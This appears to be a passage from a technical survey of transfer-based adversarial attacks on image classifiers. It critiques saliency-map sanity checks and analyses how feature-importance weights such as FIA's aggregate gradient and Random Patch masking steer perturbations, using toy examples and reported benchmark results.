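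Some of the high scores in the background follow edges there. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) analyzed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. Each pixel feeds nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights linking it to the ones that are active. In a patch of plain sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient, whether the edge belongs to the goose or to a reed behind it. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

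### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + zᵢ)

M(x) is the gradient map for image x, zᵢ is random Gaussian noise, and n is the number of copies. In the two-pixel example, copies with g at 100.5, 101.5, 102.5 and 103.5 have grass gradients of 2, −2, 2 and −2, which average to 0, while the average beak gradient stays at 0.5. Attack papers later applied the same idea to the features of a middle layer and called the result the aggregate gradient.

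About 50 noisy copies of an image were enough, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked best. That is 26 to 51 grey levels, well above the usual perturbation budget of 16. The researchers compared the maps by eye and, in a random sample of 200 images, found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than the raw ones. Noise this strong can also push pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of such values at up to 12.6 percent and argues that they add more noise to the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps every noisy copy within the range.

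Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the grainy map might be accurate if the network relies on scattered pixels. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. The researchers trained the same small network with ordinary ReLUs and with smoothed ones, and measured graininess by the average spatial frequency of the gradient map. The score was 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with smoothed ones, so much of the graininess came from the sharp bends in the network's own ReLUs. SmoothGrad lowered the ordinary network's score to 0.286, and the researchers treat this 0.104 drop as a sign of how far the averaged map departs from the real network. On ResNet-50 the drop was only 0.017.

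That departure is a drawback for someone who wants to explain the network, but less of a problem for an attacker. If an attack will move each pixel by up to 16 levels, the exact slope at the original image matters little, and the average slope over a wider area may predict the result better.

### Randomising the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layers, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 percent. These networks could only memorise the labels, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

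The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The information about the network was in the signs, and an attacker needs those too.

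The raw gradient passes the randomisation check, so it depends on the learned weights. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that passing establishes little more than this. Two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity, so a method can score very well just by being noisy. A good method's map may also need to stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the patch remains irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. In a ResNet-34, the skip connections carried so much of the signal that the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. Guided backpropagation, which fails the check, beat the raw gradient in a test on 1,000 ImageNet images that blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the fall in the network's confidence. Binder and colleagues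 conclude that the check can show whether the weights affect a map at all but should not be used to rank methods.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among the standard measures and describes a newer version that averages the result over noisy inputs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's shortcomings and uses it only as a supplementary check. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which a score travels back through the network, and finds that these can differ clearly between a trained and a randomised network even when the heatmaps look alike. A heatmap that barely changes after randomisation is therefore weak evidence that the method ignored the weights.

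*FedXCrop* (2026) randomised the layers of a crop-disease classifier from the top down and averaged the results over 40 images. With only the classifier layer randomised, the correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. After the next block was also randomised, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because low-level image structure determines much of its map. That may be right, but SmoothGrad's averaging also removes the noise that helps a raw gradient pass the test, so some of the similarity is expected.

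### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested importance scores by deleting the pixels they rank highest. Running the same network on the altered images would be misleading, because it was never trained on images with missing pixels. When the researchers replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell to 0.5 percent. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered images reached 63.5 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

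Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains five new networks from scratch. The lower their accuracy, the better the scores. These are the accuracies in percent with 90 percent of the pixels removed:

| Pixels chosen by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Chance | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
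| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Raw gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

The raw gradient did worse than chance on all three datasets. Plain SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap and Food-101, where accuracy was 65.0 and 83.1 percent, almost as high as with nothing removed. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging, did far better than any method in the table.

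The raw gradient probably fails partly because of how the pixels were ranked. Hooker and colleagues ranked them by signed score, so removing the top 90 percent leaves the tenth with the most negative gradients, which can be as informative as the most positive ones. On Birdsnap, keeping only the tenth of pixels with the highest SmoothGrad scores gave 64.6 percent accuracy and keeping the lowest tenth gave 65.0 percent, compared with about 38 percent for a random tenth. Both the highest and lowest scores seem to mark useful parts of the bird. Squaring the raw gradient, which removes the sign, made it slightly better than chance.

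The success of SmoothGrad-Squared is also hard to interpret. Squaring the gradients before averaging them prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. In the two-pixel example, the grass would score 4 and the beak 0.25, so the method does not work by averaging the fluctuations away. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tends to remove whole objects, but left the reason open.

Later work suggests that the test itself favours such maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing a map improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) examined this systematically. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 62.0 percent after removing 90 percent of the pixels at random, but 5.3 percent after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Neither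 choice uses any knowledge of the network. Blurring an existing map improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. Blurring also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on a variant of the test designed to remove other biases.

Much of SmoothGrad-Squared's large lead may therefore come from the shape of the areas it removes. The ranking by sign is the more likely reason that the raw gradient did worse than randomly chosen pixels. The bias does not explain that result, because randomly chosen pixels are about as scattered as pixels can be.

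### Unfaithful scores and model-specific scores

Attack papers often treat a noisy gradient map as a sign that the scores will not transfer to other models. Wang, Guo and colleagues write that raw gradients carry information specific to the source model, and cite maps with large values outside the object, which they say "may be caused by the model-specific solution space". This argument combines two separate complaints, that the maps are noisy and that the scores depend on the source model.

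A score is unfaithful if it does not reflect how much a feature matters to the source model. For example, the grass pixel above has a gradient four times that of the beak, but it can hardly move the logit. A feature can also have a large effect but a gradient near zero, a problem known as saturation. A score is model-specific if it is correct for the source model but high for a feature that other networks do not use. Suppose the source model has learned to associate a faint texture in the grass with geese, and erasing the texture lowers its goose logit by 3. A high score for the texture is then accurate for the source model, but if the target model does not use the texture, erasing it will not change the target model's goose logit.

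An unfaithful score wastes part of the perturbation on features that matter little. This weakens the attack on both the source and the target, so it lowers transferability only indirectly. A model-specific score directs the perturbation to changes that fool the source but not the target, which is the problem transfer attacks try to solve. More faithful scores would not solve it, and could make it worse by fitting the attack more closely to the source. I-FGSM, for example, uses accurate gradients but still transfers poorly.

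The two complaints also call for different tests. One can test faithfulness by changing a feature in the source model and measuring the logit, but testing whether a score is model-specific requires looking at other networks. Randomising the weights does not do this, because it involves only one network. Remove-and-retrain comes closer because it trains new ones, and *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes it as indicating the key features of a dataset more than measuring one particular model. But the new networks in the original test all have the same design as the old one and learn from images with the pixels already missing, so the result does not show which features existing networks share.

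Noise in the gradient could still make an attack transfer less well, even though the gradient describes the source model accurately. The positions of the bends in a network's function depend on its weights, so the fluctuations in the source model's gradient are unlikely to match those in another network's. This reasoning suggests, without a measurement to confirm it, that averaging the gradient could help an attack transfer while making the scores less faithful to the source model.

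A later attack, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), averages gradients over randomly masked copies to "neutralize model-specific information" and then blurs the resulting weights, on the grounds that the regions a network uses to recognise a class are often clustered. Song and colleagues' argument implies that the blurring adds no information about the source model, so any benefit must come from the clustering assumption, which can also hold for the target model.

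## How does a weight decide which features an attack changes?

An importance score describes a feature, but an attacker can change only pixels, so the attack needs a rule for turning scores into pixel changes. An early attack used the scores to choose the few pixels it changed. Later attacks put the scores into the loss, where they determine whether the attack tries to raise or lower each feature.

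### Picking pixels by their derivatives

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used pixel saliency to build an attack that later papers call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. The attacker first chooses a wrong class, then uses the table to find, for each pixel i, aᵢ, the derivative of the chosen class's output, and bᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of all other outputs.

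score(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and 0 otherwise

Brightening a high-scoring pixel raises the network's output for the chosen class and lowers its output for the others. The attacker brightens the highest-scoring pixel, recomputes the scores and repeats until the network outputs the chosen class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. The same formula with its signs reversed finds pixels to darken.

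Few pixels satisfy both conditions alone, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs. Suppose one pixel has a = 4 and b = 0.2, and another has a = −1 and b = −3. Each scores 0 by itself, but together they have a = 3 and b = −2.8, for a score of 8.4. b adds information beyond a only if the outputs are logits. Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so b would equal −a and the score would be a².

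On LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the attack made the network predict the chosen class 97.1 percent of the time and changed an average of 4.02 percent of the 784 pixels, or about 32. The attack limits how many pixels change, whereas the usual perturbation budget limits how much each pixel changes. These 2015 results come from a white-box setting, so they don't measure transferability.

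### Losses that measure distance

Feature-level attacks usually alter the whole picture, and the loss determines how. For a pixel p, the chain rule splits the gradient of the loss L into two factors for every feature f in the attacked layer:

∂L/∂xₚ = Σ_f (∂L/∂A_f) × (∂A_f/∂xₚ)

The attacks differ in the first factor, which is how the loss changes with the feature. The second factor, how the feature changes with the pixel, depends on the source model and the current image.

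Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, maximised the plain distance between feature maps in an attack called NRDM (neural representation distortion method). With A for the original features and A′ for the altered ones, the loss is

L = ‖A′ − A‖₂

The bars with the subscript 2 stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The loss uses neither the true label nor any class score. Its derivative at a feature is (A′_f − A_f)/L, which has the same sign as the feature's change so far. Before the first step, no feature has changed, so the derivative gives no direction to follow, and Naseer and colleagues start by adding random noise. After that, the loss increases when features that the noise raised rise further and those it lowered fall further.

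In the two-channel example, raising the beak feature from 4 to 5 increases the distance from 0 to 1, which counts as progress even though it raises the goose logit S by 0.75. Lowering the feature to 3 gives the same distance but lowers S by 0.75. If each of the five active features moves by 0.5, the distance is 1.12 whichever way they move, but S can range from −0.375 to 2.375.

Such a loss can still succeed, probably because a large enough disturbance ruins the patterns that later layers recognise. In the 2018 tests, NRDM images made on VGG-16 reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 95.3 to 5.1 percent, while MI-FGSM images reduced it to 16.9 percent. Similar attacks also disrupted other tasks, and one cut the score of RetinaNet, a network that locates objects, from 53.8 to 5.2. But MI-FGSM did better against models with ensemble adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues also found that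 Inception and ResNet source models did not allow enough distortion within the budget.

In these tests, NRDM ran for up to 100 steps and MI-FGSM ran for ten. When Wang, Guo and colleagues gave both attacks ten steps in 2021, MI-FGSM transferred better from VGG-16 to Inception-v3, so the extra steps probably account for much of NRDM's original lead.

The slightly earlier attack TAP, from Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), keeps the cross-entropy loss J and adds two terms:

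L = J + λ × (feature distance, summed over layers) + η × (smoothness of the perturbation)

The constants λ and η balance the terms. Before measuring the distance, TAP replaces the size of each activation with its square root, so that a few large values do not dominate. The smoothness term averages the perturbation over every 3 × 3 block of pixels and sums the absolute values of these averages. Opposite changes to neighbouring pixels cancel in the average, so the term favours perturbations that vary gradually, which convolutions are less likely to smooth away. Unlike NRDM, TAP has some guidance on the direction in which to change the features, because its cross-entropy term increases as the true class becomes less likely.

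With Inception-v3 as the source, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for MI-FGSM. When the source was VGG-16, TAP reduced it to 28.1 percent and was slightly less effective than the basic iterative method, which reduced it to 24.5 percent with neither of TAP's added terms. Zhou, Hou and colleagues added the distance term partly because gradients shrink as they pass back through a deep network. They note that VGG-16 has relatively few layers and much larger gradients, so the term helps less there.

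### Sorting features by activation

The feature disruptive attack, from Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, gives each feature a direction. Its aim is to lower activations that support the current prediction and raise those that do not. To decide which are which, it compares each feature in the original image with the mean of all channels at the same position:

L = log ‖A′ where A was below the mean‖₂ − log ‖A′ where A was above the mean‖₂

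The attacker maximises the sum of this loss over every non-linear layer. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation does not necessarily support the prediction, but find the approximation usable in practice.

The example shows where it can fail. In the top left corner, the activations are 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. FDA lowers the beak feature and raises the plumage feature, and both changes reduce S. At each of the other three positions, the activations are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, so FDA treats plumage as support for "goose" and lowers it, which increases S. If every feature moved by 0.5 in its assigned direction, S would rise from 1 to 2.25. Optimizing the actual loss would still lower S at first, because each norm responds most to the largest feature in its group, and both of these are in the top left corner.

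FDA severely disrupted the source model's features. In white-box tests with a budget of 4, it fooled Inception-v3 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.2 percent for PGD. It also pushed the original label down to an average rank of 669 out of 1,000 classes, compared with 525 for PGD. Ganeshan and colleagues then gave the images to a captioning system that started from Inception-v3 and was trained further. The system's score on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, fell from 103.2 to 4.9 with FDA but only to 48.0 with PGD. Pure noise scored 2.8, so FDA had removed nearly all the information the captioning system could use.

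FDA did not transfer well between models in the 2021 comparison by Wang, Guo and colleagues. FDA images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 barely more often than MI-FGSM images did. The comparison may have put FDA at a disadvantage, though, because they applied it to a single layer, while the original version attacked every non-linear layer.

### Attacking the heatmap

Two attacks from 2020 replaced activation size with importance scores that depend on the class. These scores are called "attention" in both papers but are unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

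Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, added a term based on Grad-CAM-style maps to the classification loss. These maps come from gradients with respect to neuron outputs, according to *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022). Changing a channel with a large weight alters the map more than making the same change to a channel with a small weight, so the term directs the perturbation toward features that matter to the class. Wu and colleagues argue that networks of different designs are likely to rely on the same critical features. They report better results than the leading attacks of 2020 in both white-box and transfer tests.

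If the map keeps Grad-CAM's final ReLU, it stays at 0 wherever negative evidence dominates. In the example, the added term would therefore give the attacker no reason to strengthen white plumage at the three zero positions, even though doing so lowers S.

Attack on Attention (AoA), by Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, makes the heatmap itself the main object of the attack. The map comes from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that separates the evidence for one class from the evidence for others. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of changing it, all with ResNet-50 as the source. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled two other networks:

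| Loss | What the attacker tries to do | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | make the true class less likely | 67.8 | 38.7 |
| Suppress | shrink the true class's map | 66.8 | 43.9 |
| Distract | change where the map is bright | 67.1 | 45.4 |
| Boundary | reduce the true class's total minus the runner-up's | 50.2 | 34.1 |
| Logarithmic boundary | reduce the ratio of the two totals | 74.9 | 50.1 |
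| AoA | combine the ratio with cross-entropy | 78.7 | 53.3 |

The two boundary losses compare the same totals, but the one that uses their ratio transfers far better than the one that uses their difference, possibly because the attacker can reduce the difference by enlarging both maps, as long as the runner-up's grows more. Doubling both totals doubles the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. Chen and colleagues chose the ratio because the size of heatmap values varies greatly between models.

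Each of these totals is a sum of absolute values, so shrinking the map of the true class can remove evidence against the class as well as evidence for it. Removing evidence against the class works against the attacker.

Chen and colleagues altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images using AoA and a technique that computes gradients on darkened copies of each image. On the resulting dataset, DAmageNet, 13 normally trained networks had error rates above 85 percent, and five adversarially trained ones had error rates above 70 percent. The attack could change a pixel value by up to 25.5 levels but also limited the average change, so these error rates are not directly comparable with results at a budget of 16.

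### The weighted loss

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues published in 2021, computes an importance weight for every feature in one layer and uses the weights as coefficients in the loss. We can derive the loss from the definition of a gradient. If w_f is the derivative of the true class's logit with respect to feature f, then for small changes

S(A′) ≈ S(A) + Σ_f w_f × (A′_f − A_f)

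An attacker wants to make S(A′) as low as possible. The original features and their weights are constants, so the only part that the attacker can influence is

L = Σ_f w_f × A′_f

FIA minimises this sum while keeping every pixel value within the budget. The derivative of the loss L with respect to a feature is the feature's weight, so the attack can reduce the loss by lowering features with positive weights and raising features with negative weights. The size of the weight is how much the loss changes per unit change in the feature.

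With the raw gradients from the example, the loss starts at

L = 0.75 × (4 + 0 + 0 + 0) − 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1

Raising the beak feature by 1 increases L to 1.75, so the attack avoids this change, which the distance loss would reward. Lowering the feature by 1 reduces L to 0.25, and raising all four plumage features by 1 reduces L to −1. L equals S in all three cases because the toy network is linear after this layer, but in a deep network they diverge as the features move away from their original values.

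The losses judge single changes to the example as follows:

| Change | Effect on S | Distance loss | FDA | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, top left, 4 to 5 | +0.75 | progress | setback | setback |
| Beak, top left, 4 to 3 | −0.75 | progress | progress | progress |
| Plumage, top left, 1 to 2 | −0.5 | progress | progress | progress |
| Plumage, bottom right, 1 to 2 | −0.5 | progress | setback | progress |
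| Plumage, bottom right, 1 to 0 | +0.5 | progress | progress | setback |

### From weights to pixels

An attack usually cannot move each feature in its preferred direction, because one pixel affects many features. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the beak feature by 0.02 and one plumage feature by 0.04. The gradient of the weighted loss at that pixel is

0.75 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.005

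The gradient is negative, so the attack brightens the pixel. This slightly strengthens the beak, which has a positive weight, but the gain in plumage outweighs it. If the plumage weight were −0.3 instead, the gradient would be +0.003 and the attack would darken the pixel. The sign of a weight therefore determines whether strengthening or weakening a feature helps the attack. When features require opposite changes to a pixel, the relative sizes of their weights determine which change the attack makes.

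FIA scales all the weights together to unit length, which turns 0.75 and −0.5 in the example into about 0.42 and −0.28. The scaling doesn't affect the conflicts, because the ratio of the weights stays the same. It doesn't affect the steps either, because FIA updates the image with MI-FGSM, which rescales the gradient anyway. The only change to the update is a minus sign, because FIA minimises its loss.

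A negative weight can also have no effect. If the attacked layer ends in a ReLU and a feature there is switched off, small changes to the pixels leave it at zero, and no gradient passes back through it. Raising the feature would lower the weighted loss, but the attack has no gradient for finding pixel changes that would raise it. Other changes to the image may switch it on later.

The choice of weights affects even the first step. Suppose the weights are raw gradients and every path from the pixels to the logit runs through the attacked layer. By the chain rule, the products of ∂S/∂A_f and ∂A_f/∂xₚ sum to exactly ∂S/∂xₚ, so the first step is the same as in an ordinary attack on the true class's logit, whichever middle layer the attacker chose. Later steps differ because FIA keeps the weights it computed at the start, while an attack on the logit computes a new gradient each time. In *Enhancing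 the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) object that fixed weights cannot consistently reflect how the network behaves during the attack.

The loss also includes only the true class, so it does not push the network toward any particular wrong class. It shares a weakness with other logit-based scores, which can give a large weight to a feature that supports every class equally.

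### Results for the weighted attack

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared FIA with the older attacks in 2021. These are the success rates in percent for images made on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| NRDM | 90.2 | 60.3 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| FDA | 81.3 | 42.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 |

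FIA fooled the source model slightly less often than MI-FGSM but fooled other networks far more often. With VGG-16 as the source, it fooled Inception-v3 95.7 percent of the time, against 80.3 percent for MI-FGSM. However, against an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, FIA images from Inception-v3 succeeded only 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.4 percent for a combination of three other transfer techniques. Adding FIA to that combination raised its success rate to 50.9 percent, so the weighted loss contributed something the other techniques lacked.

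Researchers who propose an attack usually choose which attacks to compare it with and what settings those attacks use, as the differences in NRDM's steps and FDA's layers show. Wang, Ge and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark includes more than a hundred transfer attacks, found that some fail to beat established baselines under the same settings. They suggest that earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

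FIA's advantage in the table also reflects two changes, since it uses a weighted loss and averages the gradients that serve as weights over altered copies of the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested these separately by running the attack with an unweighted distance, with raw gradients as weights, and with averaged gradients as weights. The averaged weights had the highest success rate by a wide margin in every case, so much of the improvement came from the averaging, not just from using a weighted loss.

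## How does averaging over altered copies of the image refine the weights?

FIA averages its gradients over randomly corrupted copies of the image. Later attacks keep this procedure and mainly change the type of corruption.

### The aggregate gradient

Wang, Guo and colleagues compute this average, the aggregate gradient, in four steps:

1. Copy the photograph and set each pixel value to zero with probability p, the drop rate.
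2. Run the copy through the source model and compute the derivative of the true class's logit with respect to every feature in the attacked layer.
3. Repeat with new random masks until there are N gradients.
4. Add the gradients up, feature by feature, and scale the result to unit length.

As a formula:

w = (1/C) Σₙ ∂S/∂A, computed at the image x ∘ Mₙ

Mₙ is the nth mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image. C is the length of the summed gradient. Wang, Guo and colleagues use 30 copies, with a drop rate of 0.3 against normally trained models and 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. At a rate of 0.3, each mask sets about 80,000 of the goose photograph's 268,203 pixel values to zero.

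The masks are not used after this. The attacker puts the finished weights into the weighted loss and takes ten ordinary MI-FGSM steps on the whole image. DIM, an older attack, instead randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. Wang, Ge and colleagues note in their 2026 benchmark that attacks of that kind can also average gradients over several altered images, which reduces the variance introduced by the alterations.

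The procedure resembles SmoothGrad, but its alterations are larger than any the attack can make. Dropping a pixel value from 200 to 0 changes it more than twelve times as much as a budget of 16 allows. The weights therefore describe how the source model responds to a picture with much of it missing, rather than to the images the attack can produce.

The same average can guide a targeted attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* computes it for both the attacker's target class and the original class, then combines the two averages to move the image toward the target class and away from the original.

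### What survives the average

Random masks destroy fine detail but leave the outline and general texture of the goose. Wang, Guo and colleagues reason that the gradients for features of the object will be similar in every copy and add up. Gradients for model-specific features should fluctuate from copy to copy and largely cancel.

Suppose the attacked layer has only two features, one that responds to the beak and one that responds to a faint texture in the grass. Four masked copies give these gradients:

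| Feature | Intact image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Sum | Aggregate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Grass | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

Dividing the sum by its length, √(2.4² + 0.7²) = 2.5, gives the last column. The raw gradient already has unit length, so its weights are 0.6 for the beak and 0.8 for the grass, whereas after averaging the beak has the larger weight.

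The change matters when a pixel affects both features. Suppose that brightening it by one level lowers the beak feature by 0.02 and raises the grass feature by 0.02. With the raw weights, the loss changes by

0.6 × (−0.02) + 0.8 × 0.02 = +0.004

The attack minimises the loss, so it darkens the pixel, which strengthens the beak. With the aggregate weights, the change is

0.96 × (−0.02) + 0.28 × 0.02 = −0.0136

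The attack now brightens the pixel and weakens the beak. If the target model ignores the grass texture, an attack using the raw weights would have increased the model's confidence that the picture shows a goose.

If the fluctuations are independent from copy to copy, the standard deviation of their average over N copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A standard deviation of 1 for a single copy falls to 0.45 with five copies, 0.18 with 30 and 0.16 with 40, so the last ten copies add very little and may not be worth computing.

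Averaging removes unstable gradients, which are not always the model-specific ones. If the source model relied on the grass texture as steadily as on the beak, the two features would receive equal weights. The method assumes that model-specific signals are also unstable. This is plausible for faint patterns spread over a few pixels, which a mask easily breaks up, but less so for a broad cue, such as green surroundings, that one network uses more than others.

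### Drop rate, number of copies and kind of damage

Wang, Guo and colleagues tried drop rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 5 to 40 copies, using Inception-v3 as the source and four other models as targets. Success rates rose with the number of copies and gradually levelled off, consistent with the 1/√N rule. At a drop rate of 0.5, the masks destroyed too much of the picture's structure and success fell considerably. The best drop rates were 0.2 to 0.3 against normally trained models and about 0.1 against adversarially trained ones.

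In a supplement, Wang, Guo and colleagues replaced the masks with other kinds of damage and transferred the images from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. Random masks reached 83.5 percent, Gaussian noise 65.8, a median filter 62.5, Gaussian smoothing 60.2 and JPEG compression 59.8. NRDM, which uses no weights, had scored 60.3 percent on the same pair of models, so the median filter, smoothing and compression did about as well as using no weights.

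Randomness may explain part of the result. Smoothing, median filtering and JPEG compression involve no chance, so unless the attacker varies their strength, every copy is identical and averaging changes nothing. Gaussian noise does vary between copies, and it came first among the four. It might have done better still at another strength, which the supplement doesn't give. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the type of alteration matters, but weaker evidence that masks are the best type.

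### FIA's results in 2021

Adversarial images made with FIA on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 83.5 percent of the time, twice the rate of MI-FGSM. FIA's lead over stronger baselines was smaller. DIM reached 64.6 percent, and PIDIM, which combines DIM with noise spread over patches of pixels, reached 70.5 percent. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that FIA's average gain over competing methods was 9.5 percentage points for normally trained target models.

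The gain also varies with the source model. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, FIA fooled Inception-v3 about as often as PIDIM did (81.1 versus 80.5 percent) and Inception-v4 slightly less often (77.5 versus 78.0 percent). With VGG-16 as the source, FIA fooled every normally trained target more than 92 percent of the time. It also fooled the hardest adversarially trained model 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for MI-FGSM. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller networks make better sources because larger ones have more local optima where an attack can get stuck.

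FIA does more computation than its rivals, with 30 gradients for the weights on top of ten attack steps. To even this out, the supplement gives the other attacks 40 steps. These are the success rates from Inception-v3:

| Attack | Inception-v4, 10 steps | Inception-v4, 40 steps | ResNet-152, 10 steps | ResNet-152, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6 | 37.3 | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| DIM | 64.6 | 77.3 | 36.3 | 44.5 |
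| PIDIM | 70.5 | 78.6 | 56.3 | 47.9 |
| NRDM | 60.3 | 74.8 | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| FIA (30 gradients, then 10 steps) | 83.5 | | 64.9 | |

According to the supplement, the baselines tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit. MI-FGSM did get worse on both targets, but the other three improved by 8 to 15 points on Inception-v4, which cut FIA's lead over the best of them from 13 points to 5. On ResNet-152, a less similar network, FIA's lead grew from about 9 points to 17. FIA therefore stays ahead on both targets when computation is equal.

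The ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues (a test that removes parts of a method one at a time) comes closest to measuring the value of averaging. They compared a loss without weights, one weighted by the raw gradient and one weighted by the aggregate gradient:

L₁ = Σ |A − A′|

L₂ = Σ w_raw × (A − A′)

L₃ = Σ w × (A − A′)

The attacker maximises each loss. Since the original features A and the weights are constants, maximising L₃ is equivalent to minimising FIA's weighted sum. L₂ and L₃ differ only in their weights, so L₃'s large advantage over L₂ must come from replacing the raw gradient with the average.

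That replacement still combines two changes, because it masks the image and averages over several copies. Testing a single masked copy would have shown the effect of masking without averaging, but the smallest number of copies tested was five.

### Masking patches instead of pixels

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* that dropping single pixels removes too little. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the remaining pixels still carry most of the missing information. At a drop rate of 0.3, the chance of losing all nine pixels in a given 3 × 3 block is 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. The isolated black dots also add grainy noise, which can disturb the gradients for the object.

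The Random Patch Attack divides the mask into square patches and selects each patch with a probability of 0.3, or 0.2 against adversarially trained models and transformers. It multiplies the selected patches by random numbers between 0 and 1, so they darken by varying amounts instead of turning black. The patch width cycles through 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels from one copy to the next. The rest of the method is the same as in FIA.

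In the 2022 results, with Inception-v3 as the source, Random Patch beat FIA on Inception-v4 (85.7 versus 83.5 percent), ResNet-152 (68.4 versus 64.2) and VGG-16 (75.3 versus 71.9). Its largest gain over FIA on a normally trained target was 8.3 points, with ResNet-152 as the source and Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target. But Random Patch averaged over 60 copies and FIA over 30. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two attacks using 30 copies each. With Inception-v3 as the source, Random Patch still led by an average of about 3 points on the four normally trained targets. With VGG-16 as the source, it had no lead on normally trained targets but beat FIA by about 10 points on transformers.

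*SMP-Attack* also compares the two methods. In its supplement, with ResNet-50 as the source, FIA fools ten other convolutional networks 78.1 percent of the time on average, and Random Patch fools them 83.9 percent of the time. On eleven transformers, the averages are 41.2 percent for FIA and 48.8 percent for Random Patch. The supplement's figures for Inception-v3 on normally trained networks are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so they do not count as a second measurement.

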